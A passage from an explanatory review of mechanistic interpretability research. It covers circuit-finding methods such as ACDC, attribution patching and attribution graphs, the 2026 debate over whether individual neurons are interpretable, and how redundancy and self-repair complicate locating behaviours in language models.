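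The full circuit fails the completeness test. It looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost the entire original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

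Another gap is that all these tests left the MLPs intact, so the circuit explains how information moves between words but not what the MLPs do to it on the way. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

Knowing the circuit helped predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a sentence that also repeats the right name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted the same kind of sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

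### What a layer sweep would have shown

The table places the 26 heads by layer and by the word at which they act.

| Layer | At "went" | At the second "John" | At "to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 duplicate token | – |
| 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 previous token | – | – |
| 3 | – | 1 duplicate token | – |
| 4 | 1 previous token | – | – |
| 5 | – | 3 induction | – |
| 6 | – | 1 induction | – |
| 7 | – | – | 2 S-inhibition |
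| 8 | – | – | 2 S-inhibition |
| 9 | – | – | 2 name mover, 2 backup |
| 10 | – | – | 1 name mover, 1 negative, 4 backup |
| 11 | – | – | 1 negative, 2 backup |

The circuit has heads in 11 of the 12 layers, but never more than half of the heads in any one of them.

Wang and colleagues did not report a sweep of the residual stream, but the positions of the heads allow a prediction. Suppose the original sentence is the clean prompt, and the corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. A researcher patches the clean stream into the corrupted run, one word and one depth at a time. If the circuit is roughly right, the curves should look like this:

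- At the second "John", recovery starts at 100%, because this word is the only difference between the prompts. It stays high until layer 7 and falls towards zero after layer 8, once the S-inhibition heads have copied the information to "to".
- At "to", recovery stays near zero through layer 6, climbs in layers 7 and 8, and then remains high.
- At "went", recovery is zero at every depth. The word comes before the change, so its stream is the same in both runs.

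These curves would correctly show that the deciding information reaches the last word in layers 7 and 8. But the heads in those layers neither detect the repeated name nor fetch the right one, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model identifies the indirect object there.

The first curve is flat over layers 0 to 6 because each stream patch includes the results of all earlier layers, but those layers still matter a great deal. Removing the three duplicate token heads, in layers 0 and 3, left the circuit with a logit difference of only 0.60. Removing the two previous token heads, which act at the word where the sweep would show no effect, left a logit difference of 1.31.

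Patching each layer's attention output, instead of the whole residual stream, would reveal more of the steps, but it would add together the effects of heads that work in opposite directions. Layer 10 contains both a name mover and a negative name mover, so the layer's total effect understates the effect of each head. When Wang and colleagues removed both negative name movers, the circuit's logit difference rose to 4.07, higher than the full model's.

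### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which every component has an edge to every later component that can read its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such edges.

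ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces the value an edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then compares the reduced graph's predictions with the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. With G for the full model, H for the current graph and H′ for the graph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good if

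KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On indirect object identification, every head in ACDC's circuit was among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the exact circuit when it replaced them with zeros. Researchers can't choose the settings this way for a real language model, because they don't know the correct circuit in advance.

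ACDC is also slow, because it needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Let L be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and let e be the value that an edge carries. Then

change in L from corrupting e ≈ (e corrupted − e clean) × ∂L/∂e

The derivative is the rate at which L changes as e moves away from its clean value. Suppose e is a single number, 1.0 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run, and the derivative is 3. The estimated change in L is (0.2 − 1.0) × 3 = −2.4, so corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference by 2.4. If e is a vector, the estimate is the sum of these products over its entries.

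One backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all edges at once, so the whole search takes two forward passes and one backward pass instead of up to 32,000 forward passes. ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between the two methods when they describe the compute ACDC needs as growing exponentially with the number of components.

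Attribution patching ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effect and keeps the top ones. It can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, where all its derivatives are zero. It also assumes that L changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values, which can make individual estimates badly wrong. Syed and colleagues suggest using it first to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version that uses integrated gradients to find more faithful circuits. Integrated gradients take account of the derivative at several points between the clean and corrupted values.

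Search methods that need less compute let researchers compare circuits across many tasks and larger models. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and half tested abilities such as reasoning and factual recall. The circuits overlapped little, even among the tasks that tested form. This fits the view that the same stack of layers contains many separate computations.

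But low overlap between circuits' edges doesn't necessarily mean that the circuits work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on a single task can return different edges that perform the same function. Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The circuits for grammar-like tasks did better on one another's tasks than on reasoning and recall, so they may have more in common than their edge overlap suggests.

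### Circuits made of features

Automated searches return a set of connections, but a researcher still has to work out what the connected parts do. This is hard when the parts are whole attention heads and MLPs, which do many unrelated jobs on different text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that builds circuits from features instead. The method produces an "attribution graph" of the steps behind one output on one prompt.

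The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, but here each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. With x(l) for the stream at layer l, a(l) for the strengths of the features there, and E and D for matrices learned in training,

a(l) = f(E(l) × x(l))

MLP output at layer l ≈ D(1→l) × a(1) + D(2→l) × a(2) + … + D(l→l) × a(l)

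The function f sets weak activations to zero. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, which still uses the original attention heads. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, its predictions differ too often for it to be used in place of the original without correction.

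For each prompt, the method therefore adds error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. It also fixes the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may not compute that output in the same way, since the error nodes would make up the difference even if the features imitated the original badly.

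Once these values are fixed, the effect of one feature on the input to another is a simple product:

edge = activation of the source feature × weight of the paths from source to target

A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the method prunes those with little influence on the answer. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group similar features by hand.

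### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could work out the state first, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

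In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that didn't go through the "Texas" features.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed these groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. To test the middle step most directly, they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

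The changed answers are better evidence than the changes in other features, because the experiment's design forces some of those feature changes, but not the answers, to agree with the graph. The swap shows that an intermediate "Texas" step can decide the answer, but not how much of the original answer came from that step and how much from the shortcut.

A layer sweep could find the depth at which information about the state affects the answer, but it wouldn't show that "Texas" and "say a capital" are separate inputs to the same result. This limitation is clearer in how the model does addition. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one set of paths that works out the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. The two sets run in parallel and meet near the end. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead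 of 95.

### Depth in an attribution graph

Broadly, the graphs support the idea of bands. Features tied to particular input words tend to come early, abstract ones in the middle, and features that promote particular output words late. Lindsey and colleagues also noticed that the last token usually has important features at every depth, while earlier tokens have them only in the lower layers. This suggests that the model first gathers information from earlier tokens, then does much of the remaining computation at the last one.

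A circuit can also explain the shape of a layer curve. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for which the correct completion is "DAG". In the graph, features for "Analytics" acted mostly through features that promote parts of the acronym. These sit in layer 13 and above, so the researchers expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" over a growing range of layers to level off before layer 13 and then shrink. It would shrink because the experiment stops features inside the altered range from responding to the change. Without the circuit, someone could easily mistake the shrinking for a sign that "Analytics" stops mattering at that depth.

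A feature's depth in these graphs can be misleading, though, because a cross-layer feature can write to many layers. For a prompt that asks for the country that matches Copenhagen, a graph built from ordinary transcoders had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may show a process in one early layer when the model repeats it over several.

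### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They used their own judgement, rather than a fixed test, to decide what counted as satisfying. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The largest gap in attribution graphs is attention. They include the information that heads move but not why a head attends to one word rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits why heads attended to that word, which is that "Aunt" came just before it. An attribution graph of indirect object identification would have the same problem, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the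 name movers attend. Wang and colleagues' circuit does cover attention, but it leaves out the MLPs, which attribution graphs include.

Error nodes can also hide a computation, because they have effects in the graph but no causes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a default "can't answer" response, and a graph of only active features doesn't show that suppression.

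Several groups have since applied the method to open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. In an overview on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers report that this work reproduced many of the original findings, though the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting. They also note that each graph traces the model's computation on a single prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers.

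### Splitting the weights instead

Later variants try to fill these gaps. The Neuronpedia overview mentions one extension that accounts for attention and another that replaces transcoders with a different kind of layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) makes a larger change by splitting up the model's own weights instead of training a second model to imitate its activations.

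The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u(1)v(1)ᵀ + u(2)v(2)ᵀ + u(3)v(3)ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes along one direction in its output, u. Researchers train the pieces so that only a few are needed on any given input. The model's output should then stay the same when they remove any combination of the other pieces, even one chosen to change the output as much as possible. This is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once.

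Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They could interpret many of the pieces and connect them in attribution graphs, and they edited some by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. In the attention layers, they found pieces that span several heads. The evidence so far comes from this one very small model, but if larger models work the same way, a circuit drawn with one node per head would split some computations across nodes and combine others in one node.

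Most of these methods require training before a researcher can trace any circuit. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. They expected graphs made from the model's raw neurons, which need no such training, to give useful results too.

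## The case for neurons: the network's own units are readable

Circuits built from neurons don't need a trained imitation of the model or error nodes to correct it, because neurons are the model's own parts. Interpretability research began with neurons, but most of the field had moved on by 2023. In 2026 several groups argued that this was too early. Their argument matters for localisation because a neuron is the smallest component to which researchers can attribute a behaviour. One of their experiments suggests that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing at most depths, which would make its layer number a poor guide to what it does.

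### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Some neurons, called polysemantic, fire on inputs that seem to have nothing in common. A well-known one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed to be full of them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalled two discouraging results from 2023. When Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues still called polysemanticity widespread.

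Polysemantic neurons also make circuits ambiguous. As *What are polysemantic neurons* points out, if two connected neurons encode five features each, a single weight governs 25 connections between features.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Two neurons can hold five concepts if each concept is a direction in a plane, 72° from the next. To check for a concept, the network takes the dot product of the current activations and that concept's direction. When only "dog" is active, the check gives 1 for "dog" and 0.31 for the concepts on either side, and a cut-off at 0.5 removes those two. But if "dog" and "heart" are the two neighbours of "apple" and both are active, the check gives 0.62 for "apple", which is absent, and 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart". The scheme therefore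 works only when few concepts are active at once. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts how Anthropic studied superposition by training a toy network that had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that a network may have enough dimensions for every concept and still represent the concepts along directions that don't line up with its neurons. For example, one neuron could encode the sum of two concepts and another their difference, so each would respond to both.

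Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two further reasons why researchers moved away from analysing neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Models appeared to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons at different depths hard to compare. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, so reading a single neuron would reveal little.

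### Transluce's neuron circuits

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI research organisation Transluce, traces part of neurons' bad reputation to a choice of measurement. Earlier circuit studies had often compared learned features with the entries of the MLP's output vector, which aren't neurons because each entry mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. When the researchers used the neurons' activations instead, their circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons than with entries of the output.

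They also scored neurons with a better method, called RelP. It uses the same kind of estimate as attribution patching, but takes the derivative from a copy of the model whose nonlinear parts are frozen at their current values, so the score depends less on how the model curves near one point. RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients method they compared it with used ten. They then tested the selected neurons in the original model.

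Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement. For example, "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like" rather than "likes". For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. With every other neuron held at its average activation, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about equally small. The 200 are a tiny share of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, although the count treats one neuron at two token positions as two.

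The result is among the better supported ones in this debate. Arora and colleagues published it at ICML, a peer-reviewed conference, and found more evidence for it in two Gemma 2 models. But the circuit is more complicated than the number 200 makes it seem. The neuron tests left attention running normally, so they don't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. When the researchers also cut connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, which leaves a graph too large to read without further grouping.

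### Texas again, in neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons. Another language model had already written descriptions of the neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

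The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. Suppressing "Texas", for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. They then steered only the most influential "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, on 50 similar questions. In most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

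The groups match those that Anthropic found with learned features in a different model. The match is less surprising given that the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew what they hoped to find. The descriptions of individual neurons also don't always fit the group names. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as promoting words that end in "un". The steering results are stronger evidence, because choosing the neurons by hand doesn't determine what the model answers.

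The groups don't correspond to layers. The two "Texas" neurons are in layers 6 and 21, and the "state" group runs from layer 0 to layer 21.

### Ordinary causes for mixed neurons

Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

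The essay attributes InceptionV1's unreadable last layer to faults in its architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. By the essay's count, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Networks stayed broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

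For language models, the essay proposes that a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The weakness of this idea is that people can link almost any two concepts after the fact. Following a neuron through training is a better test because it shows whether the intermediate steps occurred.

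In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Current models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron compares the stream x with two learned vectors, g and u, and adds a multiple of a third vector, w:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

contribution to the stream = a × w

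SiLU passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. If g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, a is about −5.7 and the neuron strongly subtracts w. If g·x is −3 instead, a is only about 0.3. So g·x works as a gate and u·x sets the sign, and a neuron can play one role when it adds w and another when it subtracts it.

Counting poles therefore allows a neuron to have two jobs without being classed as mixed. The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation must be to be excluded from the audit, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges both points and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

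### Grouping firings by their role

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings by their causes and effects, not by whether the texts that activate it look alike. For a given firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They call this the firing's subcircuit, and they cluster similar subcircuits into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare "Tornado" mode. Modes are more useful for circuit analysis than similarity of texts, but a neuron with one mode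 can still fire on texts that look unrelated, so the finding doesn't contradict older observations of neurons that do.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the predictions in place of the missing neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
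- Agents wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% comes from a fairly easy test, because random text is usually about something else. Text about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from text about Utah. The simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting the right activation strength at the right token, though it covers only strong activations.

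High scores for neurons also need to be compared with scores for units that have no special status. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights. A random direction in the space of neuron activations also has texts that activate it most, and an agent could describe those too. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines for this reason. High neuron scores support the claim that neurons are natural units only if they exceed the scores for random directions.

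### Testing the sparsity claim on other models

Tigges and colleagues also found that few neurons matter for any one token. In each layer, they kept only the 7.8% of the chosen experts' neurons that were most active on that token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by just 2.9%.

Later that month, an outside group ran a version of this test on 23 open models (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

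| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

Goodfire's figure also excludes one "shared" expert in Qwen3.6, which runs on every token and which Goodfire's test left untouched. With that expert counted, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, the model can stay within the same loss with 12%.

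The outside test supports the claim that a minority of neurons accounts for most of the computation, but 7.8% isn't typical, and 286,000 neurons per token is a long list. The test didn't measure whether each of those neurons is readable. Outsiders had not tested Cammarata's 90% estimate by the end of November, but the inneratom-ai group plans a separate labelling study of it.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises another doubt about Goodfire's results, which is that they may depend on the texts used. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs like these, and a description based on ordinary text may fail on them.

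### What a neuron writes, and at which depth

Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, put more weight on what a neuron adds to the residual stream than on what makes it fire. They read its output vector with the J-lens. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

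In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Polysemanticity in the older sense could still be common. A neuron that adds one concept in some texts and subtracts another elsewhere would not be counted, because it never does both at the same time. The result also relies on the J-lens, which can only show content that the model could put into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some token positions corrupt the average used to build the lens, and they offer a corrected version.

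Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers share a format by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron in layer 10 normally adds its vector at layer 10. If layer 20 used a different format, the same vector would mean something else there, or nothing. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This finding can be true even though the logit lens performs poorly in early layers, which many researchers took as evidence that the format changes. The stream as a whole changes as layers add to it, so a lens made for the last layer may give wrong results in earlier ones, even if the direction for "John" stays the same.

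If the result holds, a neuron's layer number is weaker evidence of what the neuron does. A claim that a concept "lives in layer 23" would mostly describe when the model adds it to the residual stream, since a neuron in layer 15 could have added the same thing. The result would also help explain why swapping two middle layers does so little harm. Depth would still matter, however. A "Texas" neuron can't respond to Dallas until earlier layers have made that information available at its position, and moving the neuron's output doesn't test which inputs it needs. The output also has to arrive before the layers that use it.

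Shone and Dunlap's work on facts shows another limit of the neuron view. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and they describe several paths by which a model recalls a fact. The neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. On this evidence, a fact is readable in neurons but isn't stored in a single one. The study appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog on 23 November 2026. So far, only this study supports the layer-moving result.

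### The defence of learned features

A researcher who accepts all these results may still prefer learned features. Neurons exist only in MLPs, whereas a sparse autoencoder can also be trained on attention outputs or the residual stream. The neurons in a circuit also have to be grouped before anyone can use it. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Once they had sorted their 23 neurons into groups such as "Texas", the groups served much the same purpose as learned features.

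Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, want a description of a network that holds in every context, the way source code describes a program. They think neurons can't provide one, because each neuron contributes to several features and the context determines which. Goodfire's modes are an attempt to handle this dependence on context, but they require looking up the circuit around each firing.

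Peer-reviewed evidence from image models also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the neurons of AlexNet, an early image network, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is much older than the models in the 2026 studies, so Cammarata could reply that its architecture explains the result.

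Learned features also have drawbacks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's stream made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true, but guessed that such autoencoders could be useful anyway. Turner and colleagues say that even perfect features would not remove all the confusion. Features communicate through a stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two that never interact in practice can still appear strongly connected. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

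Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that neurons may be a sensible unit for what an MLP computes, while reading the residual stream still requires directions that no single neuron defines. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do, and that superposition in both would create too much noise. In addition, the weight-splitting method tested on a four-layer model found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. It should have found more if the MLPs packed in extra computations.

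The two approaches can compete on the same practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

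## The case against a single location: redundancy and rival explanations

Layers, circuits and neurons are rival answers to the question of where a behaviour happens, and some researchers doubt that there is only one answer. A network may contain several parts that can each produce the same output, so a test that removes parts and a test that restores them can identify different locations without either being wrong.

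### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose attention heads A and B each send the right answer to a later MLP, which can raise that answer's score. In one network, the MLP raises the score if it receives the answer from at least one head, while in another it must receive the answer from both. The logit difference is 4 when the MLP raises the score and −2 when it doesn't.

| Experiment | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
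|---|---|---|
| Remove A or B from the clean run | 4 | −2 |
| Remove both | −2 | −2 |
| Restore A or B in the corrupted run | 4 | −2 |
| Restore both | 4 | 4 |

The either-head network is an OR gate. Head A or head B can supply the answer alone, so removing them one at a time identifies neither. The other network is an AND gate, which needs both heads, so restoring only one doesn't bring back the answer. Removing or restoring the MLP changes the answer in both networks. A researcher who only removed parts of the OR network, one at a time, would therefore place the behaviour in the MLP's layer and miss the heads that supplied the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda give backup attention heads as a real example of the OR gate, and a head that depends on an earlier head as an example of the AND gate.

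The effects also don't add up. When either head is enough, each head on its own accounts for none of the 6 points between the clean and corrupted results, yet removing both costs all 6. When both are needed, each accounts for all 6 points, or 200% in total. Testing combinations would solve this, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Patching one part at a time can also miss how two parts interact, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

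### Backup heads in real models

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in the indirect object circuit come close to the either-head case. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these heads compensate. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, which would make them look unimportant, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the extra contribution was supporting the answer. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

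Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head to any score that measures heads one by one in the intact model. They score each head by how much its importance grows:

score = effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

This score ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was only about 40%, so the method detects backups for particular heads and not just a general response to damage. It requires knowing the main heads in advance, and the test is somewhat biased in its favour because researchers originally identified the backups by a similar procedure. On eight other models, the heads it selected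 completed a circuit for repeated text better than random heads did, but they did better than the model's next induction heads in only five.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports that removing and replacing heads in Pythia-1B gave different results. When all eight worked examples in a prompt were labelled "cat", the model answered "cat" even for descriptions of dogs. Liu replaced the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a prompt with balanced labels, which restored 87.6% of the lost probability of "dog". Setting the heads that most directly promoted "cat" to zero didn't help. Liu concludes that the heads are enough to change the behaviour but not necessary for it. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because only one of the two heads that Liu names as the strongest promoters was among the four replaced, and because zeroing a head removes support for "cat" without adding any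 information about dogs.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation between whole layers in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. On prompts about facts, they compared each attention layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token with the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output from a different prompt. The logit should fall by at least the direct contribution, since later layers also lose the input the replaced layer gave them. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less than that.

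To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every later layer's contribution before and after the removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which often lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. Over 1,209 prompts, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

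Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the prediction improved when a head was removed. Researchers therefore can't correct ablation results by a fixed percentage.

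Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches mostly still work despite partial repair, because a search only has to separate important parts from unimportant ones, and a few parts matter far more than the rest. Partial repair is more likely to cause mistakes about borderline parts.

### Why removing a part costs so little

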